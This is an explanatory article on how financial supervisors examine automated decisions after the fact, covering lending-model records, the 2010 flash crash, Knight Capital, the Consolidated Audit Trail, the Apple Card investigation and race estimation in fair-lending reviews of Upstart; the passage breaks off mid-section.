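# Designing AI systems so that financial supervisors can examine them

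## What an examiner needs to know about an automated decision

Financial supervision is the oversight of banks, lenders, insurers and trading firms by public authorities such as central banks and securities regulators. These supervisors can demand a firm's records and send their own staff, called examiners, to inspect it. Much of the examiners' work is after-the-fact examination, which means working out from whatever evidence still exists what a firm did months earlier and whether it followed the rules. Firms now leave many of the decisions being examined to statistical and AI models, which score loan applications, flag suspicious payments and place trades, so there may be no loan officer who remembers the case.

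Suppose a US bank with $4 billion in assets uses a model to decide on personal loans. The model refuses an applicant, and the bank sends her an adverse action notice, the statement of specific reasons that a US lender must give an applicant it refuses. The notice lists a short credit history and high card balances. Eighteen months later, an examiner opens her file. By then, the bank has retrained the model twice, the credit bureau has updated her history many times, and the developer who built the model has moved to another firm.

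If a bank refuses a loan the week after an examination, examiners may not return for almost 18 months, which is an ordinary interval. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, must by law examine each of them on site every 12 or 18 months, according to its examiners' handbook, *Bank Supervision Process* (2018). The longer interval was once limited to sound banks with less than $3 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026) explains that a housing law, the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, raised that limit to $6 billion, and that regulators updated their own rules to match in September 2026. Regulators still monitor these banks remotely between visits.

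To judge the refusal, the examiner needs answers to five questions:

1. Which version of the model made the decision?
2. What inputs did the model have?
3. Why did it refuse this applicant?
4. How did the bank treat similar applicants?
5. Is the record complete, and has anyone altered it?

An examiner needs to know which version of the model made the decision, because a score that passed in March may fail in June after the bank retrains the model or moves the cut-off. The examiner also needs the inputs as they were when the model used them. These include the bureau record from that day, ratios computed by the bank's software, and perhaps a default value that filled an empty field. A new enquiry to the bureau returns today's record, which may have changed since the decision.

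The bank has already stated some reasons in its notice, and the examiner has to find out whether they match the factors that actually determined the score. To check whether the bank treated similar applicants alike, the examiner needs the full set of applications, including the approved ones, rather than a single file. All of these answers are only as reliable as the record they are based on. A dishonest manager could have altered it, or an engineer could have innocently deleted part of it to free space on a server.

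US law already requires lenders to keep some of the information an examiner needs. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, part of the regulation that implements the federal ban on discrimination in lending (Regulation B), a lender must keep the application, any other recorded information it used to evaluate the application, the notice and the statement of reasons for 25 months. When the examiner arrived, the bank still had to keep the personal loan file for another seven months. If the applicant had wanted business credit, the period would generally have been 12 months, and the bank could lawfully have discarded the file by then.

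The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.12*, lets a lender keep only the application items it entered into a system, if the system decides mechanically using those items alone. The lender doesn't need paper copies if it can "regenerate all pertinent information in a timely manner" for an examination. Neither the regulation nor the commentary mentions the version of the model, so a bank could keep every document on the list and still not know which model refused the loan.

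### How an examination works

Examiners usually have the legal power they need. OCC examiners have "prompt and unrestricted access" to a bank's books and records and may talk freely to its staff. They have the same access to an outside company's records of the services it performs for the bank. A bank that delays them risks enforcement action, and a person who obstructs them risks prosecution. But examiners can only inspect records that exist. Because some chat platforms "guarantee" the deletion of messages, the OCC told banks that any communications technology they adopt must give examiners access to the appropriate records. This is already a design requirement, but it applies to messaging rather than to models.

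The bank should have checked its own models before the examiner arrives. In model validation, people independent of the developers check that a model is sound and performs as intended. This includes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened, such as whether borrowers with good scores repaid. The term also covers comparing the model's decisions across groups of people. Internal audit, a separate function, then judges whether the validators did their work properly. It would generally not repeat that work, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies issued in April 2026.

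The examiner comes last, after the people who test the model and the bank's auditors. OCC examiners decide how far they can rely on the bank's audit work, and they rate the audit programme strong, satisfactory, insufficient or weak. So an examiner mostly reads a report on a test of the model, and sometimes a second report that reviews the first.

There are practical reasons for this. An examination covers capital, liquidity, the quality of the loan book, controls against money laundering and much more. Bank regulators told the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that they typically review AI as part of these broader examinations, if they identify it as relevant during planning. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), urges regulators to invest in training because staff who can analyse a model in detail are scarce.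 When a bank bought its model from a vendor, it may never have received the code or the data.

Supervisors also have a reason of principle to leave testing to firms, which is to keep responsibility with the firm. In the UK Financial Conduct Authority's AI Live Testing programme, the authority's technical staff work with firms that are putting AI systems into live markets. Even there, the authority leaves all testing to the firm and reviews the evidence the firm produces, according to the OECD's *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*

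Examiners sometimes do more than read a lender's reports. In its account of fair lending work in 2023, the CFPB said its teams would keep exploring open-source tools to build alternatives to lenders' own credit scoring models, according to FindKnowDo's *CFPB Highlights Agency Efforts on Fair Lending in 2023*. To build such a model, an examiner needs the lender's data.

Examiners usually work from evidence the bank supplies, so gaps in that evidence limit what they can examine. In an example from the GAO, the OCC reviewed the use of AI at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023. Many of the banks managed their models satisfactorily, but some had classed AI models as low risk, which can mean less frequent checks. The seven banks also supplied only limited information about their efforts to look for bias.

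### The kinds of evidence

The decision record is everything a firm stores about one decision: the inputs, the model version, the output, the reasons and any human actions. An examiner can combine it with evidence about the model in general and about other applicants. The possibilities for the refused loan are as follows.

| Evidence | What it can help to answer | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
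| Documents (design papers, validation reports, list of models in use, the adverse action notice) | The reasons the bank stated; which version was in use, if the bank dated its list | Design papers and validation reports describe the model in general, not this decision |
| Logs (entries that the system writes automatically as it runs) | Version, inputs, output, any human override | They hold only what the developers chose to log |
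| Outcome data (decisions on all applicants, and later repayments) | How the bank treated similar applicants | They leave the reasons open, and refused applicants have no repayments to compare |
| The stored model (the exact version, with the software that prepares its inputs) | Why it refused, and what it would have done with different inputs | It is little use for this case without the applicant's stored inputs |
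| Live access (the ability to send test cases to the running system) | How the system treats matched pairs of applicants today | The running version may not be the one that refused the loan |

Live access is often black-box access, which means the examiner can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's parameters, code or training data. This evidence is the easiest to arrange, but if the bank has retrained its model twice since the decision that led to the complaint, it may also be the least relevant, because the examiner would be testing a different model from the one that made the decision.

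The stored model and the stored inputs are much more useful together than separately, because together they allow replay. The examiner, or the bank with the examiner watching, runs the same model version on the stored inputs to check whether it gives the original output. A match is good evidence that the bank has identified the right version and inputs. If the output differs, something in the record is wrong or missing, though replay alone will not show what.

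Replay has two weaknesses. First, it works only if the same input always gives the same output. This is true of most credit scoring models, but not of language models as firms commonly run them. Language models pick each next word partly at random, so, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out, the output may vary even when the input stays the same. Second, a matching output does not prove that the record is unaltered, because a bank could change the stored inputs, run the model again and file the new output with them.

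The table has no row for the question about alteration because an examiner cannot answer it with any of these kinds of evidence while the bank controls every copy. The examiner needs a record the bank could not have changed, such as the applicant's copy of the notice or the credit bureau's log of the bank's enquiry.

### Auditability, explainability and interpretability

Auditability means the features of a system, and of the process around it, that let an outsider check what the system did and whether it met the rules. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, count documentation, traceable data and access to logs among these features, and they separate auditability from whether anyone can understand the model. This distinction is useful because a bank may run a model too complex for any human to follow and still be able to show which version ran, on what inputs and with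 what result. A bank that uses a simple points table but overwrites it every quarter may be unable to show any of this.

Official bodies do not agree on the meanings of explainability and interpretability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, such as why it refused an application. They define interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings. Under these definitions, every interpretable model is explainable, but some explainable models are not interpretable. A small decision tree, which sorts applicants through yes-or-no tests, is both, since anyone can trace the path to a refusal. A deep neural network is not interpretable, but its user can still offer a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output, though such explanations can mislead.

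The US standards body NIST reverses these definitions, using explainability for how a system reached its decision and interpretability for why it did so and what the decision means to the user. US bank regulators have defined explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", which seems closer to what Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call interpretability. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority asks how far people can understand the model's workings in non-technical terms. A bank that promises its supervisor an "explainable" model has therefore committed to little until the two agree on what the term means. Even then, explainability is a matter of degree, and a level of explanation that satisfies an applicant may be useless to an examiner.

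The usage of Pérez-Cruz and colleagues has one clear advantage for examination after the fact: it separates an explanation, which a lender can try to add after the decision, from a property that the lender determines when it chooses the model.

### The claim and its opponents

Verma and colleagues argue that developers must make AI systems auditable as they build them. Applied to financial examinations, this claim has three parts, each of which could be right or wrong independently of the others. Some evidence is lost unless the firm captures it at the time, such as the bureau record on the day of the refusal. Some exists only if the firm chose a suitable kind of model, because storing a model that nobody can interpret does not make the reasons for the refusal any clearer. And some deserves trust only if the firm could not have altered it. The claim fails for any item that the examiner can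 rebuild from material the firm would have kept anyway, such as a routine backup, or does not need in order to reach a sound judgement.

Opponents reply that supervisors should judge results, because outcome data will show whether a lender's decisions are accurate and even-handed however the model works, and a flawless log doesn't protect anyone from bad decisions. They add that design rules cost money and quickly become outdated, and the OECD article warns that rigid, overly prescriptive requirements could hold back the adoption of AI. Official US policy now partly reflects this view. The OCC's *Bank Enforcement Actions, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) directs examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation.

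## Reconstructing market events: the 2010 flash crash, Knight Capital and order audit trails

A stock market order can pass through a broker, a routing program and several exchanges in a fraction of a second, and each keeps its own record, whereas most of the evidence about a refused loan is held at one bank. Someone has to combine the order records before an examiner can judge anyone's conduct. US regulators found this hard to do after the flash crash in 2010.

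### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. Some shares traded at one cent and others at $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Two agencies investigated the crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises US markets in shares and options. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Their staffs published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash, according to *Statement by CFTC Chairman Gensler and SEC Chairman Schapiro* (2010). The final report followed on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6,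 2010 Market Events*, so it took almost five months to fully reconstruct one afternoon.

The preliminary findings were already quite specific about futures. The most important contract, the E-Mini S&P 500, traded on a single exchange, CME, whose records tied each trade to an account. By mid-May the regulators knew that some 250 firms had traded it between 2 and 3 p.m., and they were studying the ten largest holders on each side. FOW reported that they had also identified one firm that did nothing but sell between 2:32 and 2:51.

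Share trading was much harder to reconstruct, because shares traded on many exchanges and private venues with no common record. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the sources regulators had before they built a consolidated trail. They could ask brokers for "electronic blue sheets", a standard form that covers completed trades but not orders, routes or cancellations. Its standard fields included the date of a trade but not the time. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, ran another system, OATS, which put orders in time sequence but didn't cover all listed shares until 2011. Options had a separate trail, and each exchange had its own data.

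To join two records, an analyst needs a field that appears in both, such as an order number. The SEC explained that where sources shared no such field, regulators might be unable to link them accurately, or might have to do it by hand. Regulators therefore had no dependable way to follow every order from customer to broker to exchange, or to add up one customer's activity across several brokers.

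In their final report, the two staffs traced the crash to a single large sale of futures. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that a trader set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts to hedge a holding of shares. The trader used an algorithm that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes. Under this rule, the algorithm sold faster when trading volume rose, no matter who was trading. The staffs found that high-frequency firms had traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The firms were mostly passing the same contracts among themselves, and every one of those trades counted as volume.

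CME disputed this account the next day. It argued that the seller's orders were small and legitimate, and that more than half of the selling took place while the market was rising again. CFTC Commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe, although he too thought that the sale had put the markets into shock.

In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. His large E-Mini sell orders made the supply look bigger than it was and pushed the price down. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The CFTC alleged that his orders had contributed to the imbalance on 6 May, but the 2010 report hadn't mentioned him. How much they contributed to the crash is still disputed, because he switched his program off at about 2:40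 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall.

Sarao's case is a good argument for keeping records of orders as well as trades. A spoofer hopes that the order will never trade, so a record of completed trades is nearly useless for catching one. Records could not settle the rest of the dispute, however. Nobody seriously contested who sold the 75,000 contracts or when, but people disagreed about what would have happened without that sale, which no log can show.

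### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. The cause of its disaster is much clearer than that of the flash crash. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

The trouble began in SMARS, a program that received customers' orders ("parent" orders) and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. Knight stopped using one SMARS function, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where other software could still activate it. Power Peg relied on a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter earlier in the program and did not retest Power Peg.

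In July 2012, Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. On 27 July, Knight began installing it in stages on the eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one of them. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedures requiring a check.

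The programme opened on 1 August. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automated e-mails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending child orders after each parent order was complete. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the parent orders had been filled, but that information never reached SMARS.

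Senior staff could see a huge position building up in the firm's "33 Account", but the account collected positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from. Knight had not connected the account's $2 million limit to anything that could stop an order. The firm's main monitoring screen didn't display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when volume was high.

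Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, and its technology team searched for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made things worse, because Power Peg was still on those servers, and incoming orders now activated it there as well.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. Other investors paid wrong prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for over half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

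The SEC already had a rule for this kind of risk. The market access rule, 15c3-5, dates from November 2010 and applies to brokers with direct access to the exchanges. The SEC found that Knight had fallen short on all of these requirements:

| What the rule requires | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Automatic controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits | Limits for some trading groups, but no firm-wide limit that could stop an order |
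| Controls that reject duplicate orders and orders of unreasonable price or size | Checks before orders reached SMARS, but no adequate check on what came out |
| A written description of the controls, which the broker keeps in its records | An incomplete and partly wrong document |
| A review at least once a year | Reviews that never considered a malfunction in SMARS |
| A yearly certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

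Knight paid $12 million to settle, in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

The written description is the most relevant requirement here, because the SEC wanted it partly as an aid to examiners. An examiner who visited Knight in the spring of 2012 would have received a misleading description, because it omitted a trading desk that had already suffered erroneous trades. Knight did not add the desk until July. Knight's own reviewers had to spend considerable time correcting the document before they could evaluate any controls.

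After the event, the SEC could trace the failure to a code change seven years earlier and a single server missed during deployment. This was possible mainly because SMARS was a conventional program, in which a particular line of code either runs or doesn't, and enough of its history had survived, rather than because Knight had kept good records. A supervisor who looked only at results would have known by mid-morning that Knight's controls had failed, but not which control to ask for.

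### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In July 2012, a few weeks before Knight Capital's trading failure, the SEC adopted Rule 613, its main remedy for scattered trading records. The rule required the exchanges and FINRA to build a single audit trail across their markets. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, and in July 2024 the exchanges and FINRA reported that the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) was fully in place. Brokers and exchanges now report every stage of an order in US shares or listed options, from receipt through routing and changes to cancellation or execution.

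The design addresses the missing links of 2010. Each firm numbers orders in its own way, so when one passes an order to another, both report a shared number. The CAT's operator uses these numbers to link the reports, in what the plan calls a "daisy chain approach", and gives the whole chain one CAT-Order-ID. The broker also scrambles each customer's taxpayer number into a code, from which the system derives a CAT Customer ID that is the same at every broker. A regulator can then see that one person traded through three brokers without learning who the person is.

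Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, or within one second for orders that staff handle manually. They report by 8 a.m. Eastern time on the next trading day, and the 2016 plan gave the operator until the fifth day to correct errors and deliver the linked records. The CAT can therefore help supervisors reconstruct events, but it could not have stopped Knight in time.

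An invented example shows how the trail works. A customer asks Broker A to buy 500 shares of ABC at no more than $20. The broker sends the order to Exchange X, which finds a seller for 300 of them. In simplified form, the firms report four events:

| Field | Broker receives order | Broker sends order | Exchange accepts order | Exchange executes trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting firm | Broker A | Broker A | Exchange X | Exchange X |
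| Time | 10:00:00.120 | 10:00:00.150 | 10:00:00.138 | 10:00:00.139 |
| Firm's own order number | A-71 | A-71 | X-904 | X-904 |
| Shared number | None | R-5 | R-5 | None |
| Account code | C-88 | None | None | None |
| Terms | Buy 500, limit $20 | Buy 500, limit $20 | Buy 500, limit $20 | 300 bought at $19.99 |

An examiner can work backwards from the trade. The exchange's number, X-904, leads to the accepted order, and the shared number, R-5, leads from there to the broker. The broker's number, A-71, leads to account C-88, which leads to the Customer ID. A later record will show whether the other 200 shares traded or the customer cancelled them.

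According to the timestamps, the exchange accepted the order 12 milliseconds before the broker sent it. This is because the broker's clock is running slightly fast, though well within the 50 milliseconds allowed. The examiner can still tell from the shared number which event came first. But two unrelated orders at different brokers have no shared number. If their timestamps are less than 100 milliseconds apart, and 100 milliseconds is a long time in modern markets, the examiner can't be sure who acted first.

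The CAT would have worked rather well for Knight. An examiner could have added up the trades under each of the 212 parent orders and seen at once that they far exceeded what the customers had asked for. It would have been less useful for the flash crash, because it covers shares and options, and the E-Mini is a futures contract. The CAT would therefore include neither the sale of 75,000 contracts nor Sarao's spoofing.

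### Europe's rules and the missing reason

Rule 613 has no field for the algorithm behind an order, but EU rules require firms to record it. MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, has applied since January 2018, with detailed standards that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) drafted. Under these standards, order records identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision within the firm and the person or algorithm responsible for executing it. Firms give a personal identifier for a person and a code for an algorithm. The code must be unique to that "set of code or trading strategy", used consistently and unique over time. The standards also require firms that use high-frequency techniques to keep their clocks accurate to within 100 microseconds, which is 500 times stricter than the American limit for brokers.

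Some of the EU's testing rules address mistakes much like Knight's. Firms must test algorithms in an environment separate from live trading and introduce them in a controlled way, with preset limits. For each material change to the software, they must record when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. They need real-time alerts within five seconds and a "kill" function that cancels all outstanding orders at once. They must also review and validate their algorithmic trading every year, and supervisors can demand a description of a firm's strategies, trading limits and tests.

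An examiner can use the algorithm's identifier on each order to trace a suspicious trade to the right program, and the change log should then show which version was running. This identifies the version behind a trade much better than US lending rules identify the version behind a loan. The phrase "code or trading strategy" is a weakness because it seems to leave a firm some room to keep the same identifier while it modifies the program.

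To explain why the algorithm acted, the examiner also needs the program, its settings and the market data it had received at that moment, which may differ from the exchange's own record because data takes time to travel. How much these explain depends on the kind of program. The algorithm that sold the 75,000 contracts followed a rule that fits in one sentence, so anyone with the volume figures could recompute its orders. Explaining Knight's case required nine years of code history. If a firm trades with a neural network, replay can confirm that the network would place the same order again, but the reason remains hidden in its parameters. For an AI agent, the firm would also have to keep a record of the intermediate steps.

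Supervisors can do a lot without knowing why a system placed an order. The overfilled orders at Knight were a breach regardless of what caused them. But spoofing depends on intention, because the offence is placing orders while intending to cancel them. Investigators can infer that intention from a pattern of thousands of cancelled orders, but a firm whose model learned the pattern by itself could plausibly reply that nobody intended anything.

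### Cost, privacy and control of the trail

The CAT has been criticized for most of its existence, and cost is the easiest complaint to verify. In 2016, the SEC estimated that running it would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million. One reason is the volume of data. The plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, while the SEC cites 154 trillion events in 2024. Exemptions and other savings brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million, still almost three times the 2016 estimate. The SEC approved further cuts in March 2026 in its *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026).

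The second complaint is about privacy. The head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", open to government surveillance without a warrant and to foreign hackers (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The SEC has largely given way. In 2020 it let the operators stop collecting social security numbers and dates of birth, and in 2025 the names and addresses of individuals in the US. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the operators to delete the older data.

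Removing names seems a reasonable compromise. Regulators can still follow one customer across brokers, and they only need a name once they suspect something, when they can ask the broker for it. Asking is slower, and regulators have to keep the old blue sheets system to do it. Removing names also only partly addresses the security concern, since a thief could still learn a good deal about an investment firm's strategy from its orders.

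The most contested legal question has been who pays for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In July 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's 2023 funding scheme but left the system intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The court's main objection was that the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. In March 2026, the SEC replaced the scheme with a two-year arrangement that splits the CAT fee for each trade equally among the exchange or other self-regulatory body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. The ASA and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged this arrangement in the same court. In its May *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026), SIFMA, a larger industry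 group, asked to support their challenge and their request for a stay. A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all.

On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and run the CAT itself under a new Rule 17a-26, using money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data as now. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the logs for at least three years, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The 50-millisecond limit would remain for most clocks. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. The SEC has given no date for a final rule, so the CAT continues under Rule 613 for now.

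Many of the system's critics like the plan. SIFMA had called for it in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, and Legis1 lists Citadel, Nasdaq and FINRA among the supporters of public funding. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the SEC to secure the money first, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026). This worry is sensible, because Congress could underfund the audit trail in any year. It is also unclear whether the data would be safer at the SEC. Critics cited a July leak of case files against the CAT, but the leak happened at the SEC itself, as Randall (2026) reported in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT*.

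All of these arrangements depend on firms sending reports to someone else. In 2019 Raphael Auer, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, proposed replacing much of that reporting with "embedded supervision" in markets where assets exist as tokens on a distributed ledger, a shared record that many parties maintain and verify together. A supervisor would read the ledger directly and check automatically whether, for example, a bank holds enough capital against its tokens. Auer argued that a supervisor can rely on an entry only once it is "economically final", meaning that anyone who wanted to reverse it would have to pay the verifiers more than the reversal could earn. He also thought the system would still need courts and ordinary regulation, because a token is only worth something if the law enforces the claim it represents. Embedded supervision would make it much easier to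 tell whether a firm has altered its records, since the firm would no longer control every copy. But a ledger of transactions contains no more information about why a trading algorithm acted than the CAT does, and it would not show assets that a bank keeps off the ledger.

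## Investigating lending models for discrimination: Apple Card and Upstart

Decades before the SEC ordered an audit trail for shares, US lenders were keeping records that investigators could use to look for discrimination. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in the 1970s, when a woman typically needed a male co-signer to borrow. The act now bans lending discrimination based on sex, race, marital status, age and several other characteristics, and Regulation B, which implements it, requires lenders to keep records. In 2019, a dispute over the new Apple Card gave investigators a chance to find out how much they could learn about an algorithm from those records.

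### The Apple Card complaint

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Apple advertised it as "created by Apple, not a bank", but Goldman set the credit policy and made the lending decisions. On 7 November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Goldman had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference, and the entrepreneur blamed a biased algorithm. One of Apple's co-founders replied that he and his wife had had a similar experience. Within days, Goldman reviewed both women's files and raised their limits to match their husbands'.

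The New York State Department of Financial Services, the state's financial supervisor, opened an investigation. According to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), staff read several thousand pages of records and interviewed applicants who had complained. They also obtained Goldman's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints.

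They looked for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is the intentional use of a characteristic such as sex in a lending decision. Disparate impact arises when a policy that looks neutral produces worse outcomes for a protected group. To look for disparate impact, the department used regression, a standard method for separating the effect of one factor from the effects of others. It did not publish its equation, but a simple version for credit limits would be:

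credit limit = a + b₁ × credit score + b₂ × income + b₃ × debt + c × woman

The last variable is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The analyst's software finds the values of a, b₁, b₂, b₃ and c that best fit the records. If c is −$500, women received limits $500 lower on average than men with the same score, income and debt. If c is close to zero, sex made no measurable difference once the analyst had allowed for those three factors.

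The department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and found no evidence of either kind of discrimination. It also asked Goldman to explain its decision on each person who had complained. In every case, the bank could identify the factors, such as the applicant's credit score, income, debts or missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had quite different credit files, for example because only one was named on the mortgage, or because one had several cards and the other had one.

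The department was more critical of how Goldman had treated its customers. The bank could explain its decisions to a supervisor but hadn't explained them to customers, and it made new cardholders wait six months before they could appeal their limits. Federal law requires a lender to give reasons only when it refuses credit, so a woman given a card with a low limit had no right to an explanation. Goldman dropped the waiting period in November 2019. Apple later described on its website the data used in the decisions, and in June 2020 the companies started a programme to help refused applicants qualify.

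After-the-fact examination rarely goes better than this. The department doesn't describe any test of the model itself, and it didn't need one to answer the public's question. But the conditions were favourable, because the complaints came within three months of the launch and any credit analyst would recognise the factors behind the decisions. The individual explanations also came from the bank, and the department judged that they appeared consistent with Goldman's credit policy. Replaying the model on the stored inputs would have provided stronger evidence.

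### What the law had already built in

Goldman still had the applications because Regulation B requires lenders to keep them for 25 months. When the department published its report in March 2021, the oldest Apple Card applications were about 19 months old. An investigation that began two years later might have found far fewer of them.

The rule on adverse action notices also helps an investigator. A notice must give the principal reasons the lender actually relied on, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. A lender with an automated system therefore needs a way to extract reasons from its model before it refuses anyone, though how to do this with a complex model is a difficult question.

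The Apple Card case is good evidence that a supervisor can examine a lending model by its results. But the examination depended on records that regulators had required lenders to keep long before Goldman designed the card.

Those records usually omit the applicant's race and sex because, outside mortgage lending, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about them. The ban makes it harder for a lender to discriminate, but it also makes discrimination harder to detect.

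### Estimating race from names and addresses

Investigators estimate the demographic data they lack. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), one of several reports by a civil rights law firm on an online lender, describes the usual methods. The lender's data listed an applicant's likely sex, inferred from the first name using Social Security records, only when the probability was at least 80%. Applicants had given their dates of birth, so their ages did not need to be estimated.

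The race data came from Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from their surname and address. Suppose 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are then 0.4 × 3 to 0.6 × 1, or two to one, a probability of about 67%.

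The analyst then has to use these probabilities to assign applicants to groups. One method is to count everyone whose probability is above a cut-off, such as 80%, as a member of the group. Relman Colfax instead used a proportional method, in which an applicant with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counts as half an applicant in each group. It did not test for disparate impact on Native American or multiracial applicants because BISG is too unreliable for those groups.

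An invented example shows how this can blur a real gap. A lender has 2,000 applicants, half of them Black and half white, and it approves 60% of the Black applicants and 80% of the white ones. The examiner doesn't know anyone's race, but can sort the applicants by name and address into two clusters:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that an applicant is Black | 80% | 20% |
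| Black applicants (approved) | 800 (480) | 200 (120) |
| White applicants (approved) | 200 (160) | 800 (640) |
| Total approved, which is all the examiner sees | 640 of 1,000 | 760 of 1,000 |

The estimates are accurate on average, since exactly 80% of the people in Cluster 1 are Black. With the proportional method, the examiner counts 80% of Cluster 1's approvals and 20% of Cluster 2's as approvals of Black applicants. This gives 512 + 152 = 664 approvals out of 1,000, or 66.4%. The same calculation gives 73.6% for white applicants, so the estimated gap is about 7 percentage points, while the real gap is 20.

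The examiner can't just scale the figure back up. Suppose instead that the lender ignored race but was stricter with the neighbourhoods in Cluster 1, approving 64% of everyone there and 76% of everyone in Cluster 2. The totals would be identical, but the estimate of 7 points would be correct. To tell the two lenders apart, the examiner would need to know the race of at least some applicants, because even 400,000 records of the same kind would not be enough.

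The New York department did not explain how it identified the women among the Apple Card applicants. If it used first names, the error was probably much smaller than it would be for race, because most first names are a good guide to sex.

### Testing Upstart's model from the inside

The Apple Card regression has another limit. Suppose women tend to have shorter credit histories because their mortgages are in their husbands' names. An analyst who compares women only with men who have equally short histories will find no gap, even if the model penalises short histories far more than necessary. Relman Colfax argued that such controls can hide an automated model's disparate impact, because another model might predict repayment just as well with less effect on the group. To check this, an investigator has to build an alternative model.

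Upstart, an online lending platform, let an outsider investigate its model for discrimination. The machine learning model uses information that includes education to predict whether borrowers will default or repay early, and other software turns the prediction into an interest rate. Upstart refuses applicants whose rate is above the maximum of every eligible partner bank. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that using education data could penalise people who had attended historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed the finding, but it switched from grouping colleges by their average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes, with an adjustment for colleges that mostly serve one minority.

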